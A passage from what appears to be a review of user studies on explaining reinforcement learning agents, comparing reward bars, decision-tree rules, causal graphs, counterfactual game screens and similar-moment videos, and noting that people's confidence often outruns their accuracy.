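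At three decisions, the people with both explanations predicted worst and those with none predicted best. Chance alone would produce about one such decision in 14, so this is only weak evidence that two explanations overloaded people. But seeing both also slowed people by more than the delays from maps alone and bars alone added together, and people with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten times for the other three groups combined. Anderson and colleagues also found that people who saw bars reported significantly more mental effort than those who saw only maps. Having both explanations gave people the best overall picture of the agent, but it may sometimes have made the agent's next move harder to predict.

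Reward bars are better suited to the task in a later study, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022). Participants had to work out the priorities of several driving agents trained with different rewards. One agent earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for moving to the right-hand lane, while another earned 1, 3 and 8 for the same actions. Participants identified the priorities better when they saw reward bars. Seeing especially important moments from the agent's driving helped less, though adding these moments to the bars helped somewhat when the agents' priorities were similar.

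The labels on the bars name what participants had to rank, which gives bars an advantage in this test. Septon and colleagues also used HRA, so the bars may not have matched the rewards that the agents went on to collect. In a second experiment, with Ms. Pac-Man agents, the display had bars only for the chosen action, which can show what an agent expects to gain but are not enough to answer a why-not question.

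### Why, why not and when

PolicyExplainer answers why-not questions with conditions instead of rewards. In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues describe how it first trains a decision tree to copy the policy. In their three test problems, the tree matched the policy's action in at least 99% of states. This was possible because the problems had at most 10,368 states, so the tree could memorize nearly all of them.

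To answer "Why?", the program follows the tree's path for the current state and merges repeated tests of the same feature into one range. To answer "Why not?", it finds the most similar state in which the agent would take the other action and shows the rules for both states together. To answer "When?", it finds the three paths to an action that cover the most states and shows the rule for each.

The interface draws each rule as a colored band that crosses a row of features. For a why-not question, the bands for the two actions share a feature where their conditions agree and split where they don't. One example is a robot that collects boxes and has room for two, but unexpectedly carries only one at a time. A user sees it move east past a box and asks why it didn't pick the box up. In simplified form, the answer is:

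```
              free spaces     boxes
move east     1               one lies to the left of the goal
pick up box   2               one lies where the robot is
```

The user can conclude that the robot picks up a box only when it is carrying nothing. This helps the user predict what the robot will do, but doesn't reveal that the researchers had trained it to be cautious. Reward bars might at least have shown the predicted losses from picking up a second box. Another panel in PolicyExplainer shows each action's expected future score, but only as a total.

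The why-not answer also depends on which states the program treats as similar. It compares two states by measuring the straight-line distance between their lists of feature values. If one feature runs into the thousands and another only from 0 to 2, the larger one will dominate the comparison unless the designers first put both on the same scale. Each rule also comes from a path, so it can contain conditions that made no difference.

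Mishra and colleagues describe their participants as non-experts in reinforcement learning, but most had a good deal of technical training, and ten were graduate students in computer science. The study compared the pictures with written answers from an earlier system, using a simple game in which a taxi picks up a passenger.

| | Average time with pictures | Average time with text |
|---|---|---|
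| Why? | 39.7 seconds | 97.8 seconds |
| Why not? | 58.5 seconds | 86.9 seconds |
| When? | 56.2 seconds | 55.8 seconds |

The times for text leave out the cases where students gave up, so they make the text look easier than it was. Everyone who finished interpreted the answers correctly, whether in pictures or text, and students rated the pictures significantly better for understanding, trust and mental effort. But the text listed every condition under which an action could occur, while the pictures showed only a selection, so a shorter text might have done much better. The students didn't have to predict what the agent would do in a new state.

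The other three participants studied HIV and vaccines and had no technical knowledge of reinforcement learning, so they were the closest to non-experts. They looked at a policy that chooses drugs for HIV patients, while a researcher operated the interface. All three interpreted the answers correctly and found the interface easier than the text. One asked for more notes on the pictures, to help "us who don't know computer science". These participants knew what the medical features meant, but a patient might not.

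Video clips can also answer a "When?" question. In *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025), people use menus to describe a situation, such as a car that starts in lane 1 and ends in lane 4, and the program finds matching clips. This lets people explore an agent's general behavior, but they have to work out the reasons for any single decision themselves.

### One robot in a team

Why-not questions are harder to answer when several robots work together, because one robot may be waiting for another to do something. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) study teams in which each robot has its own policy and sees only its immediate surroundings. The robots don't share a clock, so even a complete record of what each one did may not show which of two tasks came first.

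Their program runs the team many times in simulation and draws a diagram of each run. Suppose that robot 2 clears some rubble and then rescues a victim together with robot 4, while robot 3 puts out a fire:

```
start ──→ rubble (robot 2) ──→ victim (robots 2 and 4)
  │
  └─────→ fire (robot 3)
```

An arrow means that one task came before another. No arrow connects the fire to the victim, so their order is unknown. The program compares the situations in which robots 2 and 4 completed the rescue with those in which they didn't, finds the shortest set of conditions that distinguish the two groups, and puts them into a sentence. If someone asks why the two robots don't rescue the victim when only the rubble is gone, the answer would be that the fire *may* need to be out first.

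"May" means that the program could not establish the order, so the fire might have nothing to do with the rescue. "Must" is based on the simulated runs, in which a task can always come first without the robots needing it. The answers can also be very long. For four warehouse robots with 19 tasks, one answer to a "When?" question involved 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones.

Twenty-one people from university mailing lists, with an average age of 24, tested the answers in a simulated rescue. The paper does not give their technical background, so it is unclear how many were non-experts. They read answers to "When?", "Why not?" and "What next?" questions, then predicted what the robots would do. They also used a comparison version that explained each robot separately and merged the results. With the new method, they answered significantly more questions of all three types correctly.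 They also rated it higher on all seven scales, including understanding and trust.

The differences were very large, but the test favored the new method. One question offered "maybe" as an answer, and another asked for every task that *could* come next. The comparison version listed only the conditions and tasks that were certain, so its readers often lacked the information they needed. The study still shows that people can use a "may" in an explanation, and they took no longer to answer.

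The study did not test the diagrams, because participants saw only sentences and maps. In a separate study of whole plans, Boggess and colleagues converted the diagrams into a table of who does what and a list of rules about the order. Twenty people answered an average of 4.25 out of six questions correctly with the table and rules, compared with 3.1 when they had a separate graph for each robot. It is unknown whether they would have done as well with the diagram itself.

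### A cause-and-effect graph for one moment

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, do show people a graph, and they draw a new one for each state. Their main example is MicroRTS, the strategy game from the study of readable programs, in which a blue player and a red player build armies. The graph's boxes stand for numbers of units, and its arrows show how more of one kind would affect another. In one state, red is producing a heavy unit and blue is building a barracks. Part of the graph looks like this:

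```
blue barracks ──(+)──→ blue ranged units ──(-)──→ red heavy units
                             ↑                          ↑
                            (-)                         │
                             ↓                          │
                       blue heavy units ──────(-)───────┘
```

More barracks lead to more ranged units, which can attack from a distance, and more ranged units lead to fewer red heavy units. This chain suggests why the blue agent was building a barracks. A few steps later, a ranged unit from that barracks destroyed a red heavy unit.

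To draw the arrows, the researchers record many games and train a statistical model to predict how each number will change. For every pair, the model makes two predictions for the current state:

effect = f(1, x) − f(0, x)

The 0 stands for an average number of the first kind of unit, the 1 for one standard deviation above average, and x for the other numbers in the state, which stay the same. The program draws an arrow only if at least 97.5% of the model's estimates have the same sign. An arrow can be read as cause and effect only if the list of numbers includes everything else that matters. It can also reflect the rules of the game or the opponent's habits as much as the agent's policy. Zhang and colleagues describe the graph as a surrogate for the agent's behavior, not an account of its internal reasoning.

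Whether some arrows appear also depends on how strong the evidence for them must be. In a graph of the agent's overall play, both arrows between blue's ranged and heavy units disappeared when the researchers required stronger evidence.

Eight people from a graduate student mailing list tried out the graphs and answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen next. Each had played strategy games for more than seven years, so they were experts in this kind of game, whatever they knew about programming. All eight answers were correct with the graph for the current state, compared with four of eight without it, although in that case people could look back at earlier states and see Shapley values for each feature.

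The researchers call this evidence exploratory, and eight answers per condition are too few to support a stronger claim. The questions also closely matched what the graph showed, so a correct answer may show only that someone could read the graph. One question asked how the agent would respond to the enemy's plan to build heavy units, and "build a barracks, then more ranged units" was among the options. Another asked which blue units would be affected first if red built more heavy units, which a person could answer by following an arrow.

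Even among these players, one was confused by the arrows that run both ways between ranged and heavy units until the experimenter explained that building more of one leaves less for the other. Another participant thought beginners would "quickly catch on" to the explanations, but no beginners took part.

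## Game screens altered until the agent acts differently

PolicyExplainer answers a why-not question with the rules for a similar state in which the agent would act differently. When an agent plays from the screen, a program can draw that state instead of giving rules, so the viewer can compare two pictures. In one study, altered Space Invaders screens helped most non-experts identify which of two agents had a fault. Altered screens are less reliable as explanations of a single decision, because an agent that receives one often doesn't take the action the screen is supposed to lead to.

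### The smallest change that gets a loan

The idea came from research on classifiers. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender that rejects an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have accepted them if they earned £45,000. This tells the applicant what would have changed the decision without describing the inside of the model.

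To find such a statement automatically, a program keeps the model fixed and searches for the changed input x′ with the lowest value of

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the changed input, y′ is the desired output, and d is the distance between x′ and the real input x. The number λ sets how much it costs to miss the desired output, and the program raises it until the output is close enough. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring the distance as

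d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD_k, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between one person's value for feature k and the median. Dividing by it makes pounds comparable with years.

Suppose a lender calculates

score = income / £50,000 + years in current job / 10

and lends to anyone who scores at least 1. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and one year in the job scores 0.7. If the MAD is £10,000 for income and 1.5 years for time in the job, earning £15,000 more is a distance of 1.5 and staying three years longer is a distance of 2. Either would be enough, and the pay rise is closer. With λ = 1, the program would change nothing, because missing the target costs only 0.09. With λ = 100 it would propose an income of £43,750, and with λ = 1,000 an income of £44,875.

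This way of measuring distance also tends to keep explanations short. Any mixture of the two changes would be farther away than the pay rise alone, so the program changes only one feature. If the formula squared each difference, the closest solution would be £9,600 more income and 13 more months in the job, which is a more complicated explanation.

The formula doesn't guarantee that the changed input could exist. When Wachter and colleagues used a cruder measure of distance on a model that predicts law students' grades, one result gave a student a previous grade average of −1.6. The problem is worse with images, because changing many pixels by amounts that people can barely see can completely change a classifier's answer. That change is an excellent counterfactual explanation according to the formula, but a viewer would see two nearly identical pictures.

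### From swapped patches to generated pictures

One way to show the change is to copy it from another photograph. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) took two photographs that a classifier had assigned to different bird species. Their program looked for a region of the first photograph that, if replaced with a region of the second, would push the classifier toward the second species. The results can look odd when the birds are in different poses.

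Later methods use image generators, which learn from many examples to produce new pictures. Much current work uses diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step. According to *FiRe* (2026), a method called DiME introduced the idea of letting the classifier guide these steps, so that the picture gradually becomes one the classifier would label differently. Such edits are hard to confine to the relevant part of the picture. Restricting them to a fixed region helps, but what the classifier responds to can shift as the picture changes, so *MaskDiME* (2026) recalculates the region throughout the process.

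Few of these methods have been tested with users. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) found only a handful of papers that tested counterfactual explanations of image classifiers on people. One was the bird study, in which 26 people learned to tell species apart. Goyal and colleagues report that people did better when they saw counterfactual explanations as well as example photographs. This is weak evidence because the 26 people were split across three conditions, and it concerns how well they learned about birds, not about the classifier.

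*Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits* (2021) came closer to testing whether people understood the model. Participants predicted whether a program that answers questions about photographs would be right about a new photograph. Every group that saw counterfactual examples predicted better than the group that saw no explanation. Generated pictures helped almost as much as real ones, at least when the edits followed regions that people had marked as relevant.

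### An altered Space Invaders screen

In Space Invaders, a ship at the bottom of the screen exchanges fire with rows of aliens and takes cover behind three barriers. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, show an agent that moves left and shoots, next to a screen with one alien fewer on which it would move right. A simplified sketch might look like this:

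```
original screen              altered screen
"move left and shoot"        "move right"

  W  W  W  W  W                W  W  W  W  W
  W  W  W  W  W                   W  W  W  W

   ▄▄    ▄▄    ▄▄               ▄▄    ▄▄    ▄▄
         A                            A
```

Their method has four steps:

1. A network called an encoder condenses the screen to 16 numbers. Another network tries to work out from these numbers what the agent would do, and training adjusts the encoder until it can't.
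2. A generator learns to redraw the screen from the 16 numbers and the agent's probability for each action. Since the 16 numbers should no longer reveal the action, the generator has to use the probabilities to draw whatever on the screen goes with it.
3. To explain a decision, the program looks for a nearby state inside the agent's own network. It starts from z₀, a compressed version of the network's reaction to the real screen, and searches for the z with the lowest value of ‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the alternative action.
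4. The program converts z into action probabilities and gives them to the generator, together with the 16 numbers for the original screen. The generator draws the altered screen.

The formula in the third step balances two parts, as the loan formula does. The first grows as z moves away from z₀, and the second falls as the alternative action becomes more likely. But the search takes place inside the agent's network, and none of the four steps checks what the agent would do if it were given the finished picture.

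Olson and colleagues first tested whether the altered screens looked real. Thirty people who were not experts in machine learning played the game for five minutes and then rated 30 screens from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real screens averaged 4.97, altered screens 4.00, and screens from a stripped-down version of the method 1.93. The paper reports no significant difference between the real and altered screens, but the gap of almost one point suggests that people noticed some flaws.

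### Finding the agent that could not see its ship

In the second study, the researchers tested whether the pictures could help people spot a faulty agent. They trained one agent normally and another with the ship hidden from it. The two scored about equally well, and people could not reliably tell them apart by watching them play.

Sixty non-experts, about half of them undergraduates, watched a video of each agent. They said which agent they thought was malfunctioning and which of four objects it could not see. They then studied ten decisions by each agent. Each decision came with the original screen, a changed screen on which the agent would supposedly act differently, and a picture that highlighted the differences. The changed screen came from the generator for half the participants, while the rest saw the most similar real frame, out of 25 million recorded steps, in which the agent had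 acted differently. Afterwards, everyone answered both questions again.

| | Generated: before | Generated: after | Real frames: before | Real frames: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the flawed agent | 57% | 90% | 63% | 47% |
| Picked the normal agent | 33% | 7% | 30% | 30% |
| Couldn't tell | 10% | 3% | 7% | 23% |
| Named the hidden ship | 0% | 60% | 0% | 17% |

The generated screens clearly helped. A second attempt at the same questions can't explain the improvement, because the group with real frames also had one and did not get better at picking the flawed agent. One passage in the paper says the real frames helped people find that agent, but the paper's figures show a fall that could be due to chance. The real frames were perfectly realistic but often too different from the original. Some had extra aliens on the far side of the screen, and in another the ship was in a different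 place, which hid the fault people were looking for.

However, the test suited the generated screens. In all the altered screens for the flawed agent, the ship stayed where it was. Participants ticked the objects each agent seemed to pay attention to, then saw a chart of their own answers before the final questions. Several said the chart had influenced them. They could therefore find the fault by noticing that one object never changed across ten examples. That required knowledge about the whole policy, but participants did not have to explain or predict any individual move.

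### Turning "go left" screens into "go right" screens

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler method and gave people a harder task. The method builds on image translation, in which a network learns, for example, to turn horses into zebras while leaving the background alone. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) had already used this technique to alter medical images. For a game, *GANterfactual-RL* sorts recorded screens into groups by the agent's action and trains a generator to translate screens from one group to another.

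The generator receives a screen and a target action and draws a new screen. Training penalizes it in three cases:

- A second network can tell the new screen from a real one.
- The second network, which also learns to predict the agent's action from a screen, predicts something other than the target action.
- Translating the new screen back does not restore the original.

The third penalty is |s − G(G(s, a′), a)|, where G is the generator, s the original screen, a the original action and a′ the target action. It discourages changes unrelated to the action, because the generator would have to undo them when it converts the altered screen back to match the original action.

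In one example, an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man does not take the shortest route to a pill. It may be avoiding a ghost, or it may not have recognized the shortest route. On the altered screen, the ghost is gone and the agent takes the shortest route, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost.

That reading is justified only if the agent acts differently on the altered screen. Huber and colleagues checked this for both methods by feeding the altered screens to the agents. The table shows how often the agents then took the target action.

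| Agent | GANterfactual-RL | Olson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, usual rewards | 59% | 28% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, rewarded for power pills | 49% | 20% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, rewarded for survival | 46% | 20% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% |
| Space Invaders, flawed | 53% | 17% |

The agents had five or six actions, so most of the older method's rates are about what random choices would produce. The check may be too strict on both methods because the agents saw the same altered frame four times. They normally see four successive frames, which show how things are moving.

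The two Space Invaders agents come from the study by Olson and colleagues, so the agent probably would not have taken the action printed above many of the altered screens in that study. Participants could still find the fault, because they only had to see which object never changed. But someone who relied on a single altered screen to explain a single move would often have learned a false reason.

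### Understanding an agent and choosing one

Huber and colleagues tested both methods with the three Ms. Pac-Man agents. The first agent had the game's usual rewards, which are highest for eating blue ghosts. The second was rewarded only for eating power pills, and the third for every step in which it avoided being killed by a ghost. Participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw five screens from each agent, with the action it took in each. One group saw nothing else. The other two groups, one for each method, could also move a slider under each screen to fade it into an altered version.

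For each agent, people chose up to two objects that they thought mattered most to its strategy. They got a point if they chose the right object and no wrong ones, so the maximum score was three.

| | No altered screens | Olson and colleagues | GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analyzed | 30 | 28 | 23 |
| Average score out of 3 | 0.80 | 1.18 | 1.65 |

People shown GANterfactual-RL's altered screens scored significantly higher than both other groups. This result is better evidence of understanding than the Space Invaders study, because people cannot tell what an agent is trying to achieve from an object that never changes. The size of the advantage is less certain. The researchers recruited 30 people per group and excluded anyone who gave nonsensical answers, rushed, or never looked at the altered screens for one or more of the agents. The last rule could not apply to the group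 without altered screens, so that group may have kept more of its careless participants.

The better understanding did not help people decide which agent to rely on. Huber and colleagues asked people which of two agents they would choose to play on their behalf, either to score more points or to survive longer, and found no significant differences between the groups. They treat this choice as a test of whether people's trust is well placed. The lack of difference is probably because the choice also requires knowledge of the game. An aggressive agent can score many points by eating blue ghosts, but many people assume that an agent that survives longer will score more.

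Participants who saw the older method's altered screens were significantly less satisfied than those who saw none, with average ratings of 3.20 and 3.77 out of 5 in the first task. Those who saw GANterfactual-RL's screens were no more satisfied than those who saw none. Some participants in both groups that saw altered screens complained about visual flaws.

### States the agent could reach

Two screens can look almost the same and still be many moves apart. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, therefore search for altered states by playing forward from the current one. RACCER tries different sequences of actions in a simulation and looks for states in which the agent would choose the alternative action. It then compares these states on three measures:

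- R is the number of actions needed to get there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- F is 1 minus the product of the probabilities that the agent would take each of those actions.
- S is 1 minus the share of simulated runs that end with the agent choosing the alternative action.

The best altered state has the lowest weighted sum of the three. Gajcin and Dusparic tested the method in a game on a five-by-five grid, where an agent has to line up with a dragon and shoot it. Trees and walls can block the shot, and trees can grow back after the agent chops them down.

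Suppose someone asks why the agent didn't shoot. In an invented example, the agent could move up one square or chop down a tree, each of which takes one move. It would move up with a probability of 0.8 and then shoot in nine runs out of ten. It would chop down the tree with a probability of only 0.1 and then shoot in seven runs out of ten. If R is the number of moves divided by a maximum of 20 and the weights are equal, the sum is 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.35 for moving up and 0.05 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.25 for chopping down the tree. The explanation would show the agent one square higher because moving up has the lower sum.

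Every altered state that RACCER produced was possible under the rules of the game and led to the alternative action. Of the states that GANterfactual-RL produced, 76% were possible and 58% led to the alternative action. But RACCER found an altered state for only 75% of the questions. In most of the remaining cases, a well-trained agent would never have needed the alternative action, such as moving left when the dragon is at the far right.

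In the user study, people saw ten states for each of two agents, with two altered versions of each state, and then predicted the agent's action in ten new states without explanations. The 63 people who had seen RACCER's altered states were right 76.19% of the time, compared with 70.94% for the 58 who had seen GANterfactual-RL's. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to about one more correct answer out of 20. GANterfactual-RL was also designed for images, not a small grid. Every group saw explanations, so the study can't show whether either method helped.

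As in the Ms. Pac-Man study, being able to predict an agent's actions did not mean that people knew when to use it. One of the two agents preferred cheap routes and the other preferred fast ones. When people were asked which agent they would choose for each purpose, they were right 53% of the time with RACCER and 59% with GANterfactual-RL, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What the car should have done before the crash

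RACCER starts from the current state and looks ahead. After a car crash, a passenger is more likely to ask what the car should have done differently. Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, answer with an alternative sequence of past actions. For example:

```
what happened     keep going   speed up   speed up    keep going   crash
what would have   keep going   speed up   slow down   keep going   no crash
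prevented it                              ▲
```

ACTER makes many slightly altered copies of the car's last few actions, simulates each one, and repeatedly recombines and changes the best ones. It keeps only sequences that would have prevented the crash, and favors those that make few, small and recent changes and would still work if the other drivers behaved differently. It found at least one such sequence for 89% of 247 simulated crashes.

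Sixty people recruited online each studied ten crashes. Half saw which action to change and what to do instead, as in the example. The other half saw only which action to change. Everyone then looked at nine new crashes without explanations.

| | With the alternative action | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Found the action to change | 42.59% | 42.22% |
| Said correctly what to do instead | 17.03% | 18.5% |

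Seeing the alternatives made no significant difference to how well people did on either task. Yet participants who saw them were significantly more confident that they understood the car's behavior, and rated the explanations as more useful, detailed and actionable. Gajcin and Dusparic call this false confidence worrying. Participants in the diabetes and house-price interviews also considered counterfactual cards the most direct guide to a better result, but the crash study suggests that such impressions are poor evidence of what people have learned.

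The two studies' results are compatible because their tasks and comparisons differed. RACCER's participants predicted one move in a small game after seeing one of two kinds of altered state. ACTER's participants had the harder task of finding a mistake in a sequence of moves among traffic. The ACTER group that saw no alternatives still had most of the explanation. Neither study shows how well people would have done with no explanation.

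### Moving bicycles around a city

Most of this research uses games, but *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, August 2026) tried the methods on a simulation modeled on New York's bike-sharing system. The policy moves bikes between five stations to prevent shortages. Its state has 38 features, including the weather and the number of bikes at each station. The researchers adapted GANterfactual-RL to such lists of numbers and compared it with RACCER and two faster variants, one that alters future actions and one that alters past ones.

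| | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER | Future variant | Past variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible states | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Training time | About 16 hours | None | None | None |
| Time per explanation | Under 0.001 seconds | 191 seconds | 35 seconds | 71 seconds |
| Features changed | 69% | 31% | 57% | 59% |

A state counted as impossible if, for example, a station held more bikes than it had room for. Nearly one in five of GANterfactual-RL's states were impossible. A program could filter these out, but someone would first have to write rules for what is possible. RACCER's states are always possible because they come from the simulation, but RACCER takes three minutes to give an answer, and a person who wants to know why the system just sent bikes to the wrong station may not wait that long.

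None of the methods came close to a minimal change. Even RACCER's explanations altered about 12 of the 38 features, and GANterfactual-RL's altered about 26. A manager who compared two such lists could hardly tell which differences mattered. The test also accepted any change of action, so sending six bikes instead of five would count as a different decision. Gajcin and colleagues did not test the explanations on people.

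### Real enough, close enough and on the right question

A generated screen can fail in two ways. It can show something impossible, as when the method of Olson and colleagues drew two submarines in Seaquest, where the player has only one. Or it can look convincing but leave the agent's action unchanged. The second failure is more dangerous for non-experts, who can notice an extra submarine but cannot know what the agent would do. A program can easily catch this failure by running the agent on the altered screen and discarding the picture if the action is wrong. GANterfactual-RL draws a screen in about a hundredth of a second, so the check would take little time, but discarding the failures would leave roughly a third to a half of questions unanswered.

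Several pictures usually pass. The one a viewer needs depends on the action they expected, as with the minimal changes in the motorway tree, so the program should let the viewer name that action.

The researchers mostly chose which altered screens their participants saw. Olson and colleagues picked the alternative action that required the largest change inside the agent's network, because the one requiring the smallest change often produced no visible difference. Huber and colleagues showed one altered screen per decision to avoid overloading people. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactual explanations, since the closest may involve something a person can't change. Several altered screens would also help people understand a game-playing agent, because a single screen with both a ghost and a pill removed doesn't show which of them mattered.

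People could also make the changes themselves. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) presents an image generator that lets users switch named concepts on or off while the rest of the picture stays mostly the same. A similar tool for Ms. Pac-Man could let a viewer remove the ghost, keep the pill and see whether the agent still takes the detour.

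## Four explanations of the same Ms. Pac-Man agents compared

Most of the studies so far used their own agents and tasks, so nobody can compare a score for reward bars in one with a score for altered screens in another. In October 2025, Towers and colleagues published a direct comparison. They gave 100 people four kinds of explanation for the same Ms. Pac-Man agents and asked which goal each agent was pursuing. Only one kind, a video of the agent in a similar situation, let people do better than guessing for every goal.

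### Four agents on the same 20 screens

The researchers trained four agents with different rewards. Three have goals that a human player might have, and the fourth tries to get caught. The last column follows from how often each agent typically earns its reward.

| Goal | Reward | In the next 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot | 13 to 20 rewards |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill or blue ghost | One or two rewards |
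| Survive | +0.5 for each step alive | A reward at every step |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each step alive | A loss at every step until a ghost catches it |

Participants answered four questions for each kind of explanation, or 16 in all. Every screen appeared equally often with each of the four agents, so anyone who relied on the screen alone and ignored the explanations would be right about 25% of the time.

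Towers's PhD thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making* (2025), describes the participants in more detail. The 61 who had never studied or implemented AI were right 36.2% of the time on average, compared with 33.0% for the other 39, so technical knowledge gave no advantage here. All but three participants had played Ms. Pac-Man at least once or twice.

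### A similar moment and the next 40 rewards

To make the videos, a program stores thousands of moments and condenses each one to 16 numbers that reflect how the agent's network reacts to the screen. For a new screen o, it looks for the stored moment i with the smallest distance

‖E(o_i) − E(o)‖

where E(o) stands for the 16 numbers. It then plays what the agent did after that moment. In an earlier version, Towers showed two five-second clips for each decision. The method works on a finished agent and doesn't require anyone to name features. But some stored moment is always the closest, even if it isn't very close, and the agent may not do the same thing this time.

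The second explanation is a summary of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate the idea with a drone that can fly up to a treasure worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. Rewards count for 5% less with every step of delay:

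```
steps from now      0      1      2      3      4     total
up (treasure)       0      0      0      0     3.26    3.26
down (coins)        0     0.95   0.90   0.86   0.81    3.52
```

An ordinary agent predicts only the two totals, which look similar. The modified agent predicts a reward for each step, plus one figure for all later rewards, and adds them up to choose an action. Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari agents to make these predictions and found little effect on their scores. Reward bars split the same total by kind of reward instead of by time.

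A chart of 40 expected rewards is hard to read without some knowledge of reinforcement learning, so Towers had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, describe it in a sentence, which participants saw with the chart. These sentences may not always have been reliable. For one Ms. Pac-Man screen in the thesis, GPT-4o described high rewards about every six or seven steps when the prompt left out the rules of the game. When the prompt included the rules, it listed nine dots in 34 steps, or about one every four steps. The first summary may have counted only the highest peaks, but a reader who relies on the frequency to identify the agent's goal could draw the wrong conclusion.

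The other two explanations concerned only the next action. One was a sentence naming it, such as "move left". The other was a SARFA heat map, which highlights the parts of the screen that affect the chosen action in particular.

### How often people found the goal

The table shows the number of correct answers for each goal, out of about 100, and the average accuracy that Towers and colleagues report for each explanation.

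| Goal | Similar video | Reward summary | Next action | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | 41 | 31 | 25 | 27 |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | 69 | 31 | 18 | 21 |
| Survive | 58 | 27 | 46 | 27 |
| Lose a life | 45 | 51 | 26 | 16 |
| Average accuracy | 53.0% | 34.9% | 28.7% | 22.5% |

Even with the videos, people were wrong almost half the time. They mostly confused goals that lead to similar behavior. When the agent's goal was to eat dots, 46 answers were "energy pills and ghosts" and 41 were "dots", perhaps because an agent that clears the maze also runs into pills. People chose "energy pills and ghosts" for 38% of all the videos, which partly explains the high score for that goal.

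People who saw the reward summary did better than guessing only for the agent that tries to lose a life. That agent is the only one with negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. For the other three goals, people were correct about 30% of the time. The numbers differ sharply between these goals, as the first table shows, and someone who knew how often each agent earns a reward could probably have told the goals apart. But when the agent was trying to survive, and so expected a reward at every step, 42 answers were "dots" and only 27 were "survive".

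The next action's seemingly good score of 46 on the survival goal mostly reflects a habit of choosing that answer. After reading the next action, people picked "survive" 144 times out of 400, and only 46 of those answers (32%) were correct. Towers and colleagues suggest that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to stay alive.

These scores may be lower than attentive readers would achieve. The survey tested comprehension at the start of each part but did not check later whether people were still paying attention. The average time per question fell from over 30 seconds to about 15, and people who took longer overall tended to score higher (correlation 0.33).

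### Heat maps that pointed to the wrong goal

With the heat maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. People most often mistook the dot-eating agent for one that hunts pills and ghosts, the hunting agent for one that tries to survive, and the surviving agent for a hunter. When the agent was trying to lose a life, 37 answers were "dots" and 16 were correct.

Towers and colleagues conclude that people consistently misread the maps because the network relied on different parts of the screen from those a person would consider important for the same goal. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence that people consistently misread the maps is weaker than the conclusion suggests. If the maps gave people no information, the most common answer would be wrong for all four goals about a third of the time. For the dot-eating agent, the wrong answer led by only 30 to 27. Only the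 result for the agent that tries to lose a life is hard to attribute to chance.

A heat map also doesn't show whether the agent is running from a bright ghost, chasing it or trying to be caught by it, and the task requires knowing this. One participant complained that the maps "don't show the chronology of movement".

### Confidence without accuracy

People rated their confidence after each answer. After each kind of explanation, they rated the ease of the task and their understanding. The first two columns of the table cover answers that people gave with confidence or high confidence.

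| | Confident answers, out of 400 | Share of these that were correct | Ease, 1 to 5 | Understanding, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar video | 271 | 57% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Reward summary | 180 | 37% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action | 220 | 28% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Heat map | 188 | 24% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

The video was the best explanation, and it would also rank first judged by the last two columns alone. The reward summary came second, but by those columns it would rank last of the four. People shown the next action did little better than guessing, although by the same columns it would seem to help people understand an agent almost as well as the video. The driving study found a similar gap, since people rated simplified text more useful than the tree that led to better predictions.

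The ratings also did not show which people had understood an explanation. The 40 people who said the reward summary had helped them understand mostly or completely were right 32% of the time, while the 32 who said it had helped very little or not at all were right 42% of the time. That difference could be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that people know when an explanation has worked.

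Towers and colleagues also compared each person's average confidence with their accuracy over all 16 questions and found a correlation of only 0.16. This is weaker evidence against self-ratings than it seems, because luck alone would typically move a score on 16 questions by about 12 percentage points, so the test could not reliably distinguish people who were good at the task from those who were not. The comparison between explanations is more convincing because it has 400 answers for each.

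The thesis contains another example of how ratings can mislead. In an earlier survey, Towers asked 26 university students to rate five explanations of Atari agents, but did not test what the students had learned from them. The students gave the highest ratings to videos captioned with the skill the agent was using, such as moving left to hit the ball. These averaged 4.0 out of 5, while heat maps averaged 2.5. A program had found the skills by grouping similar moments of play. When Towers analyzed the groups from Breakout, most had no distinctive sequence of actions, and some lasted a single action while others lasted hundreds. The captions may therefore have named skills the agent did not have, and the students had no way to notice.

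### What ratings can still show

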